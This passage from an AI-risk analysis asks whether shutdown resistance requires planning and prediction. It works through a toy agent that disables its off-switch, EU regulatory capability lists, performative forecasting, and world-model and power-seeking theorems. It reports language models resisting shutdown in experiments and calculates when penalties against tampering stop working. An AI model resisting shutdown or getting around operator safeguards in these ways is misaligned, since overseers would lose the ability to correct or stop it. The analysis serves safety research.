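The claim that a harm requires a capacity means that no system without that capacity can cause the harm. A single counterexample would refute the claim, so the natural test is to look for a way a system could cause the harm without the capacity.

Selection can produce agents that disable their off-switches because doing so earns more, even if the agents cannot plan. Suppose a developer makes two kinds of simple agent, neither of which predicts or plans anything. One kind always disables its switch at the start, and the other never touches it. The developer runs each kind many times for seven steps and keeps whichever earns more on average. The first kind earns 5 units and the second 4.70, so the developer keeps the agents that disable their switches, although no agent ever compared the two options.

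This refutes the claim as stated, but planning, or something that does the same job, still looks necessary for resisting shutdown reliably in circumstances unlike those of training. If someone moves the switch, the habit no longer works, but a planner that knows about the move can adjust. Carlsmith considers a similar alternative to his own argument. He thinks one might be able to argue for the danger from how trained systems generalise to new situations, relying less on agency and objectives, but he finds the argument strongest when it assumes that something like planning will develop.

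People can also supply a capacity that a system lacks. A system that would never think to disable its off-switch can still do so if someone tells it to. Carlsmith also allows that a planner can consist of many parts that don't plan. If so, finding no planning in any single part doesn't show that the whole system can't plan.

The test is harder to apply to behaviour that has already occurred. Yudkowsky wrote that the machine learning systems of the time were nowhere near resisting an off-switch, but some language models have since resisted shutdown in experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. These models may have foreseen that shutdown would stop them from finishing their maths problems. Training may instead have given them a habit of finishing what they start, or they may have misunderstood which instruction took priority. All three explanations fit the behaviour, but only the first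 involves much planning.

If nobody finds another route, that is some evidence that the capacity is required, but it may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. Proofs would be stronger evidence, and theorists have offered some for the claim that agents need world models.

### Working forward from a list

Yudkowsky left a note on his page to list the dangerous uses of AI and link them to the cognitive abilities they require. A LessWrong post, *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, proposes making the same links but starting from the abilities. The post describes itself as an initial version that took 30 to 60 minutes of work, and it invites readers to point out flaws.

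The post divides what a task requires into knowledge, physical abilities and cognitive abilities. It concentrates on cognitive abilities because knowledge does nothing by itself, physical abilities are relatively easy to monitor, and almost every dangerous action needs some thinking. It then proposes taking a catalogue of risks and a taxonomy of 15 to 50 cognitive capacities, and asking which risks each combination of capacities might enable. It starts with capacities because it's difficult to tell which ones a dangerous task strictly requires, and waiting until a system can perform the task would be too late.

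The number of combinations is a serious difficulty. Each capacity is either in a combination or not, so n capacities give 2^n combinations. Fifteen capacities give 32,768 combinations, which one person working full-time would need nearly three years to assess at ten minutes each. Fifty give about 1.1 × 10^15, which an automated system would need about 36 years to assess at a million per second. The system would then have to repeat the work for each risk it had not considered the first time.

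Treating capacities as present or absent also leaves out their degree. An agent that plans seven steps ahead disables its switch and one that plans six steps ahead does not, but both count as able to plan. If each capacity had three levels, even the short taxonomy's 15 capacities would give 3^15, or about 14 million, combinations.

The post suggests that a research team, AI tools or volunteers could share the work, and says that if the analysis still proved intractable, this would show how complex the problem is. But any list of 50 items has 2^50 combinations, even a list with no connection to AI, so the count alone is little evidence of how complex AI risk is. Most combinations may be uninteresting, or their risks may follow a simple pattern.

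Analysts also don't need to check every combination. A system that gains an ability can normally still do what it could do before, so if three capacities are enough for a harm, every larger combination that contains them is enough too. With 50 capacities, this settles 2^47 combinations, or an eighth of the total. If a harm requires a certain capacity, analysts can also skip the half of the combinations that lack it. Ten well-supported requirements would reduce 10^15 combinations to about 10^12, and thirty would reduce them to about a million. Working back from harms is a good way to find these requirements, so combining it with the forward method works better than using the forward method alone.

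Another shortcut is to study only combinations of up to three capacities. Fifty capacities yield 20,875 such combinations, which is a manageable number, but analysts would miss any danger that needs four or more capacities at once.

The post calls the forward method "generally superior" because it reduces confirmation bias. Analysts would start with a set of capacities and ask, as an attacker might, what it could enable, rather than defend their existing beliefs about which capacities lead to a given risk. This has some merit, because an analyst who works back from shutdown resistance will probably think of planning right away and stop there. Having to consider every pair of capacities may lead them to a combination that nobody had suspected.

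But the analysts' beliefs also affect the taxonomy and the catalogue of risks, before they consider any combination. Asking what a set of capacities could enable also encourages people to find something. An imaginative analyst can probably tell a story that connects memory, attention and spatial reasoning with a catastrophe, and the method has no step for rejecting a bad story. Looking for a route around a requirement is at least an attempt to prove the analyst wrong. The post also recommends starting with the combinations that appear most likely to enable the most critical risks. This is sensible given how many combinations there are, but it brings back the beliefs that the method was supposed to set aside. The post offers no evidence that analysts who work forward are less biased. Researchers could check by giving separate teams the same combinations, including some that experts consider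 harmless, and counting how often the teams agree and how often they raise false alarms.

The post doesn't choose a taxonomy, but researchers can find one in a survey of earlier research. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues drew on cybernetics, machine learning and safety engineering because they worried that AI safety research had concentrated on too few kinds of system. They first list characteristics that researchers already know or strongly suspect to be relevant to safety, including whether a system has a model of itself and whether it is disposed to modify itself. These two are connected because a system with a self-model can predict the effects of changing its own goals or behaviour, and can then include such changes in its plans.

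Their second list covers characteristics that might be relevant, and sorts many of them into levels. Under anticipation, a system may have no model at all, or it may have models of the world, its own body, other agents or its own mind. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, got high scores without any model, but couldn't anticipate that a move would get its player killed. Under self-modification, a system may change nothing about itself, change what it has learned but not its learning algorithm, or change any part of its code. These levels are more informative than a yes or no. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that their list isn't exhaustive and doesn't fully consider performance, autonomy or generality, so it can't show whether a general measure would have done as well.

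### A list in European rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a list of this kind. Developers can choose to follow the code to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025) applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, and lists 14 kinds of capability as possible sources of this risk.

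All four capacities appear in some form. Planning and forecasting share one entry, "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". Self-reasoning has its own entry, which covers a model's ability to reason about itself, its implementation or its environment, and to detect whether someone is evaluating it. Another entry covers the abilities to self-replicate, self-improve or modify the "implementation environment". This includes much of self-modification, though it doesn't expressly mention a model changing its own goals. The ability to learn new tasks adaptively also has an entry.

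Planning and forecasting share one entry, although a model can be good at one and poor at the other. If a developer reports a high level for that entry, readers can't tell whether the model can estimate the chance that its operators will switch it off, compare two plans seven steps long, or both. The list also groups these abilities with very different ones. Some, such as the ability to help people acquire chemical or biological weapons, are close to being harms, while processing images and audio is a basic feature of many harmless products.

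The European Commission separately lists ten propensities, including "power-seeking", and thirteen affordances and other factors, such as access to tools and the level of human oversight. A risk may come from one source or several in combination. Developers use the three lists, which have 37 entries in total, to identify risks, and then write scenarios for how each risk might materialise. The code doesn't ask them to examine every combination. They must also always consider four specified risks, including loss of control, so part of the analysis starts from a harm and works back to its possible sources.

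The entry on loss of control lists self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking among the possible sources of the risk, but it doesn't mention planning or forecasting. Carlsmith argues that planning is a large part of what makes power-seeking likely. A developer who relied on this entry alone could test for power-seeking and neglect planning, one of its main causes, though the longer list should prevent that.

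These lists apply only to models that are general enough. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (quoted in Open Future's 2025 consultation response). The Act doesn't say how much generality is significant, and the Commission's guidelines leave the term undefined, according to the legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

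In practice, the European Commission relies on computing power. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. Some models that meet these criteria don't qualify, however, and some that don't meet them do. The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many, but the Commission can also designate models by other criteria (European Commission, 2025).

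The EU first asks how general and how large a model is, and only then which dangerous capacities it has. This is a reasonable way to save effort, because nobody could test every AI model for 14 capacities, and a broad model is more likely than a narrow one to have several of them. The rules exclude a weather model, which seems harmless since it only predicts. But they might also exclude a specialised system that could plan far ahead and break into computers, if it had a narrow range of tasks and took little compute to train.

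The experts who led the drafting doubt that the computing threshold will work for long. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggest that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They suggest the Commission update the number or explore thresholds that take account of what models can do. The second option would make specific capacities part of the initial test as well.

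### What makes a component useful

Researchers can use a capacity to explain or predict a harm only if they can define the capacity without mentioning the harm, measure it, and show that it affects whether the harm occurs.

"Capabilities to evade human oversight", another entry on the EU list, is poorly defined. Any system that evades oversight has this capacity by definition, so citing it doesn't explain how the system evaded oversight. Carlsmith's advanced capabilities have a milder form of this problem. He selects tasks by how much power they bring, which he acknowledges can change dramatically as society and technology change. Each task on his list, such as hacking, is easier to define than the group as a whole.

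Capacities that are close to a harm are still worth testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, reports that every company policy the group studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, for example for helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. (Google DeepMind has also set thresholds for instrumental reasoning itself.) A test of whether a model can help make weapons requires few assumptions about how that ability would lead to harm, but a model may fail the test until shortly before it becomes dangerous. A test of planning could give an earlier warning, but a less direct one, because most long-range planning is harmless.

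Even clearly defined capacities can be hard to measure. Carlsmith warns that it may not be easy to tell whether a system is planning at all. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the computer game StarCraft, carries out complex strategies over long periods, but he considers it an open question how far it represents the long-term consequences of its moves. Testers who looked only at how long its strategies last might overestimate how far ahead it plans.

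Researchers need more than a correlation to show that a capacity affects safety. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues include only characteristics with a causal link to safety, and point out that an AI system's price might correlate with its safety without causing it. The most direct evidence comes from changing one capacity and keeping everything else the same. This is simple in the switch example, where researchers can extend the horizon from six steps to seven without changing the 0.1 danger or the list of plans. It is much harder with a language model, because training that lengthens its plans may also improve its forecasts or teach it more about its own situation. For some capacities, testers can leave the model unchanged and vary what they give it. For instance, they could tell it about the off-switch in only half of the trials and compare its behaviour between the two halves.

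## Prediction

Prediction and planning can be cleanly separated in theory, but in practice it is hard to change a language model's forecasts without also changing how it plans. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI combines a theory of prediction with a theory of choice, and its formula shows what each contributes. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He also says its major drawback is that it is uncomputable, meaning no program could calculate its choices exactly.

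### The two halves of AIXI

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. It counts rewards up to a final step m. The formula has two parts:

- *Choice:* aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)
- *Prediction:* ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The prediction line adds up the weighted forecasts of every computable world ν. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the world, and each extra bit halves the world's weight. Suppose only two worlds are possible. In one, which takes 10 bits to describe, the operators never use the off-switch. In the other, which takes 13 bits, they use it with probability 0.1 at each step. The simpler world has eight times the weight, so the predicted probability of shutdown at the first step is 1/9 × 0.1, or about 0.011.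 If the operators then shut down another agent of the same kind, this rules out the simpler world and the predicted probability rises to 0.1.

The choice line uses those forecasts to pick an action. Each Σ averages over what the agent might perceive next, and each "max" represents the agent then taking the best action available. Working back from step m gives the action with the highest expected total reward.

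Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* describes the theory behind the choice line as suited to active agents in known environments. Someone has to supply the true probabilities, as the switch example does by stating the 0.1 danger. The theory behind the prediction line, which Ray Solomonoff began developing in the 1960s, is suited to passive prediction of unknown environments. By itself, it gives a probability for whatever comes next but no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in *The New AI* that AIXI's forecasts converge on the true probabilities as it interacts with its environment, provided that environment is computable.

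*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI also achieves the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's single measure of general intelligence. Even this top scorer has two separable parts, one that predicts and one that chooses actions. Removing the second leaves an ideal forecaster that never acts to earn a reward.

### Forecasts that change their subject

Instrumental reasoning requires actions and a further goal. A pure predictor seems to have neither, since the probability it assigns to being switched off doesn't depend on whether that would be good or bad. But its forecasts can affect what happens if people read them. Researchers call this performative prediction.

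Suppose a bank has a 24% chance of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast. If a widely read system publishes a probability p of failure, some depositors withdraw their money, and the chance becomes f(p) = 0.24 + 0.4p. Publishing 24% raises the true chance to 33.6%. Publishing 33.6% instead would raise it to 37.4%. If the system keeps updating its forecast to match the new chance, the forecast approaches the fixed point of 40%, where f(0.4) = 0.4, which is the only forecast that is still right after people have read it.

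Developers often judge forecasters by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes, as long as the report can't affect the outcome. At the fixed point, the expected score is 0.24. If the system instead publishes 20%, the true chance is 32%, so the forecast is wrong by twelve percentage points, but the expected score improves to 0.32 × 0.8² + 0.68 × 0.2² = 0.232.

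*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, has cases where the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point. Under relatively mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not a fixed point.

The 20% forecast scores well because publishing it calms depositors and makes the outcome easier to predict. A system that publishes it for that reason is choosing an action for its effects in order to be accurate, even if it has no preference about what happens to banks. Whether training produces such a system depends on the method. Repeatedly fitting forecasts to past outcomes, and treating those outcomes as given, leads to the 40% forecast, while rewarding whichever forecast scores best after publication leads to the 20% forecast.

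The effect also needs an audience that reacts, and AI forecasters are starting to have one. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that his customers use its system in trading decisions and that this probably already has a small impact on markets.

### Predictors that simulate agents

A predictor can also end up doing a planner's reasoning because it is predicting a planner. Working out which moves are good helps to predict a chess grandmaster's next move. If someone gave an accurate predictor the records of the agent in the switch example and asked what came next, it would have to compare 4.70 units with 5, or find a shortcut to the same answer, and then report that the agent disables the switch.

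*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines the risks of getting useful work from a powerful predictor by specifying a condition, such as that a text is an excellent research paper, and asking what would follow. The output could be dangerous even though the predictor has no aims of its own, because the author it simulates might have some. The paper calls this "simulation risk" and argues that it grows as users ask for more, because they must then condition on something less likely.

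Bayes' theorem shows how this could happen. Suppose the predictor thinks that 1% of the papers it might be completing come from a malign AI and 99% from humans. If a human paper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being brilliant and an AI paper has a 1 in 2 chance, then conditioning on brilliance raises the probability of AI authorship from 1% to about 83%. (The figures are mine.) Conditioning on a rare trait wouldn't change the probability if the trait were equally rare for both kinds of author, so the risk comes from asking for things that dangerous agents do unusually well.

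Hubinger and colleagues say that conditioning on a good outcome can still be substantially better than just hoping for one if the predictor puts the chance that a malign superintelligence already exists well below 50%.

### People and programs that act on forecasts

The simplest way to get instrumental reasoning from a predictor is to connect it to something that acts. Suppose a predictor predicts that the agent will earn 4.70 units on average if it leaves the switch alone and 5 if it disables it. A one-line program that carries out the plan with the higher figure will disable the switch. The predictor doesn't choose between the plans, and the program can't forecast anything, but together they do on a small scale what AIXI's two lines do.

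People already act on AI forecasts. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the company FutureSearch bets when its AI's forecasts differ from the market's, and its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Mantic has provided a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector and has also worked for the British government.

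It matters whether a person or a program makes the final choice. A person who learns that robbing a bank would be profitable can still decline because, as Thorstad argues, people also care about other things. The one-line program would decline only if someone had written those other concerns into it.

### The defence of question-answering systems

These dangers don't show that prediction is dangerous by itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites several safety proposals that rely on passive oracles, which only answer questions and so avoid the problems of agents. Their reasoning is sound, within limits. Better forecasts don't give a system a reason to stay switched on, and in each case above, someone had to add something else: training that rewards the effects of a forecast, a request that calls for a dangerous author, or a program that acts on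 the answer.

Developers can leave these ingredients out, but doing so has a drawback. For instance, they could score the bank forecaster only on forecasts that nobody saw before the month ended. It would then gain nothing by calming depositors, and it would forecast 24%. But that figure is accurate only for a month in which nobody reads the forecast. If published, it would be wrong by nearly ten percentage points, so the safer system is less useful to a bank regulator.

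A harder problem for the defence is that today's best forecasters aren't pure predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had sent out three subagents (copies of a model working on parts of the question) and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%. Searching appears to help a great deal. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that one system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse on live questions when its developers removed search.

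A system that chooses a website because reading it will help answer a question is reasoning instrumentally, though only about research and for a few minutes. This is far from resisting shutdown, but it supports Bostrom and Gwern's prediction that people will find reasons to make their tools more like agents. The defence shows that a very good predictor needn't pursue goals in the world, but it gives little reason to think developers will keep building predictors of that kind.

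### Whether competent agents must be able to predict

Planning requires prediction, because planning means comparing sequences of actions by their predicted results. But perhaps an agent can be competent without either. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly. The agents in the earlier selection example, which disable their switches out of habit, are a crude example of this.

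According to the good regulator theorem, an influential result from 1970, anything able to control a system is in some sense a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that, under strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that the controller always takes the same action in the same state. An agent that takes the same action in every state meets this condition, so one that always disabled its off switch without observing anything would count as a model of its environment.

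Their own theorem is about agents that can pursue many goals. It makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules don't change, and the agent can see which state it is in. The agent can also get from any state to any other.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
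- The agent's choices contain no randomness. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of such an agent contains a world model, because anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out the approximate probability of every transition in its environment.

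The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.3 whenever the agent pushes it. An observer who doesn't know this probability lets the agent choose between two goals for the next 20 pushes, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. When r is 5, "more than 5" is the better choice, with a 58% chance of success. When r is 6, "at most 6" is better, with a 61% chance. An optimal agent therefore switches goals when r rises from 5 to 6, and the observer can conclude that the door opens on about 6 pushes in 20, or 30% of the time. A less competent agent may switch at a somewhat different point, which makes the estimate less precise.

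If P is a true transition probability and P̂ the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 at a depth of 101 and at most 0.0068 at a depth of 10,001. Even for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the error at the greater depth is at most about 0.02. An agent that can complete very long tasks must therefore have learned its environment's probabilities accurately, even if it often fails.

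The theorem complements two better-known kinds of inference. A planner uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find the goal. Richens and colleagues use the policy and the goal to find the world model. Since the method needs only the agent's choices, testers could in principle use it on a system whose internal workings they can't inspect.

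An experiment also applied a simplified version of the method to agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell at roughly the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, although the environment was tiny compared with those deployed systems face.

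The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents. If the goal is to reach some state on the next step, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to get there. It makes the same choice whether two actions have chances of 60% and 40% or 6% and 4%, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover even rough limits on the probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind. Similarly, in the switch example, an agent with a horizon of one or two steps gains nothing by disabling the switch, so it leaves the switch alone whether the danger is 0.01 or 0.9 and doesn't need to forecast the danger.

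Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate, but the agent must still learn about its environment. Cifuentes also shows that the result holds for agents competent at far fewer goals than the original statement requires.

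The assumption that every state is reachable from every other one is a bigger problem for arguments about shutdown. An agent that its operators have switched off for good can't get back to any other state, so an observer can't offer it bets on how often shutdown will happen in the next 20 attempts. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a competent agent must know its own risk of permanent shutdown. It also guarantees little about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, then with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 the error could be nearly five times the probability itself. Even if an agent's policy contains the information, the agent doesn't necessarily use it to plan, as Richens and colleagues say.

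According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, so it can leave out a great deal. For the switch, the model needs only two numbers, the danger at each step and the danger after the switch is disabled.

The theorem gives some support to measuring general ability rather than specific capacities. Where its assumptions hold, broad competence at long tasks is evidence that a system can predict, even if nobody has tested its forecasts. But a system can predict well without being competent at such tasks. Solomonoff's predictor, for example, forecasts as well as AIXI but never acts.

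### A better forecast in the switch example

In the switch example, we can easily vary the agent's prediction while keeping its seven-step horizon, goal and list of plans the same. Suppose the agent estimates the danger at 0.05 per step when it is really 0.1. It now expects 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁷ = 5.73 units from leaving the switch alone and 5 from disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. It will actually earn only 4.70 units on average. If better data corrects its estimate, it disables the switch.

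The agent tampers with the switch only when it puts the probability that the operators will use it above about 0.084. If the agent forecasts accurately, the operators are therefore most likely to lose the switch when they expect to need it.

Better forecasts can also make the agent safer. If it had estimated the danger at 0.1 when it was really 0.05, correcting the error would stop it from tampering. The agent must also predict whether tampering would work. Suppose the operators would shut it down immediately after a failed attempt, before it had earned anything. Trying to disable the switch would then be worth 5 units times the probability of success, so the agent would need to be about 94% confident of success before trying. An overconfident agent would try anyway, but a more accurate one might see that the operators were watching and leave the switch alone.

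### How well AI systems forecast real events

Until recently, the best human forecasters clearly outperformed AI systems. Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval in which AI forecasters ("bots") and human professionals ("Pros") answer some of the same questions. Metaculus compares a team of the best bots with a team of ten Pros, using a score that is zero if they do equally well and negative if the Pros do better.

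| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus chose the bot team based on how well the bots did on the other questions. The Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

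*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap, with a p-value of 0.935, so the data give almost no reason to think either team is better. Individual Pros still took six of the top ten places in a combined ranking, including the top four. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots.

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The rest are generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower scores are better). By July 2026, several systems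 were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The ForecastBench result warrants caution because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024. The institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same criticism more forcefully, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

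Another difficulty is that a system could do well on the market questions by mostly copying the current market price, which forecasters receive with each question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous post, calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August did worse than the price they had received. After a correction for the number of tests, no forecaster reliably beat it.

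Some earlier claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for instance, claims that its system matches superforecasters on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions this result because a system with internet access can find hints about what happened. Metaculus's tournaments avoid this problem, and humans answer the same questions in the same season, so they seem to me the better evidence. Their results also suggest that AI is nearly on par with humans.

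In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to hundreds of people and bots, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He still thinks AI systems are now close to human performance, which he didn't think a year earlier.

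Average scores can hide errors that matter for a particular decision. An agent that estimates the probability of danger from its off-switch as 0.05 when it is 0.1 has an expected Brier score of 0.0925 instead of 0.09. The 0.0025 difference is an eighth of the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025, yet the error determines whether the agent disables the switch.

Most questions in forecasting contests ask what will happen, but a planner needs to know what would happen if it took a certain action. Scott Alexander discusses this difference in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told Alexander that they expected the systems to improve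 gradually on these questions as they get smarter. They wouldn't guess whether the systems were now better or worse at them than the average smart person, but they thought top superforecasters were still ahead.

Even a good answer to a conditional question may not help a planner, because one event can predict another without causing it. If voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already failing, an opposition victory predicts a bad economy but does not cause it. An agent could mistake correlation for causation in the same way when deciding whether to tamper with its off switch. Suppose operators closely watch the systems they distrust, and so shut them down more often, and these systems are also the ones that tamper. Tampering and shutdown will then be correlated in the records even if tampering does not make shutdown more likely.

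Each election happens only once, so it is difficult to check a forecaster's causal claims. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see how much difference the decision made and how close the AI's forecast was.

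## Planning

To plan, an agent lists the actions it could take, predicts the state each would lead to, and repeats this from each new state until it reaches its planning horizon. It then assigns a value to each final state, works backward to calculate the value of each action it could take now, and chooses the action with the highest value.

### Passing values back from the end

Passing values back is the least obvious step. In the switch example, let V(k) be the number of units the agent expects from its last k steps if it leaves the switch alone. With no steps left it can earn nothing, so V(0) = 0. With one step left it has a 0.9 chance of earning a unit, so V(1) = 0.9. With two steps left it has a 0.9 chance of earning a unit and reaching the one-step position, which is worth 0.9, so V(2) = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9) = 1.71. In general, V(k) = 0.9 × (1 + V(k − 1)), which gives V(7) ≈ 4.70, as before.

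In many problems, the agent also makes choices later on. At each one, a planner passes back only the value of the best available action. Each "max" in AIXI's formula performs this step.

Working backwards can save a lot of computation. An agent with two actions at each of 20 steps has about a million sequences to compare, but if the same few situations keep recurring, it can value each situation once per step and reuse the result. In chess, positions rarely recur, and with about 30 legal moves in each position, there are roughly 22 billion sequences seven moves long. Chess programs therefore look mainly at promising moves, stop well before the end of the game, and estimate the value of the positions they reach.

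### A longer horizon in the switch example

Only the horizon changes in this table. The agent still earns one unit per step, and the danger from the switch is still 0.1.

| Horizon (steps) | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.71 | 0 | Leave it alone |
| 6 | 4.22 | 4 | Leave it alone |
| 7 | 4.70 | 5 | Disable it |
| 20 | 7.91 | 18 | Disable it |
| 100 | 9.00 | 98 | Disable it |

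The agent loses 2 units by disabling the switch, however far ahead it looks, but the benefit grows with every step it counts. If it leaves the switch alone, it can never expect more than 9 units, because its operators will eventually use the switch.

The horizon also affects how well a safeguard works. With a horizon of seven steps, a penalty of half a unit for defying the operators is enough to stop the agent. With 20 steps the penalty would have to exceed 10 units, and with 100 steps it would have to be 89. Developers could therefore find that a mild aversion to tampering works on a short-sighted agent, and wrongly assume that it will work on a successor that plans further ahead. A longer horizon wouldn't weaken the safeguard of removing "disable the switch" from the agent's list of plans, but it would give the agent more reason to look for another plan with the same effect.

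Looking further ahead can also make an agent safer. Suppose the operators always notice tampering after step 10 and then shut the agent down permanently. Disabling the switch now earns at most 8 units. An agent that looks 7 to 20 steps ahead still disables it, but one that looks 21 steps ahead leaves it alone because it expects to earn 8.02 units by doing so.

### Whether most goals favour staying on

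The switch example assumes a goal that rewards the agent for every step it runs. But Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals, so theorists have asked what a planner with an unknown goal would do.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that always choose the best possible plan in an environment with finitely many states. Each state has a reward, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A lower γ therefore acts much like a shorter horizon. If the switch example had no last step, an agent with γ = 0.8 would leave the switch alone, because that would be worth 3.21 units and disabling it 3.20. With γ = 0.85, the agent would disable the switch, because that would be worth 4.82 units and leaving it alone 3.83.

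Their main illustration is a small decision graph. An agent at a junction has three options:

- It can shut down, which puts it in a state it can never leave.
- It can go right, through an entrance, to a room with two states. It can stay in either one for as long as it likes or move between them.
- It can go left, through an entrance, to a similar room, except that it can stay in only one of the two states. If it visits the other, it has to come straight back.

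Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. They leave out the reward for the state it is already in, since it can't affect that, and rescale the total so that it doesn't grow without limit:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for state s, and V*(s, γ) is the total reward from the best plan that starts there. Suppose each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that has shut down receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can settle in the better of two states, and the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. The shutdown state therefore has a power of 1/2 and the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, and the difference is the value of being able to choose later.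 The state in the left-hand room where the agent can stay has a power of 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

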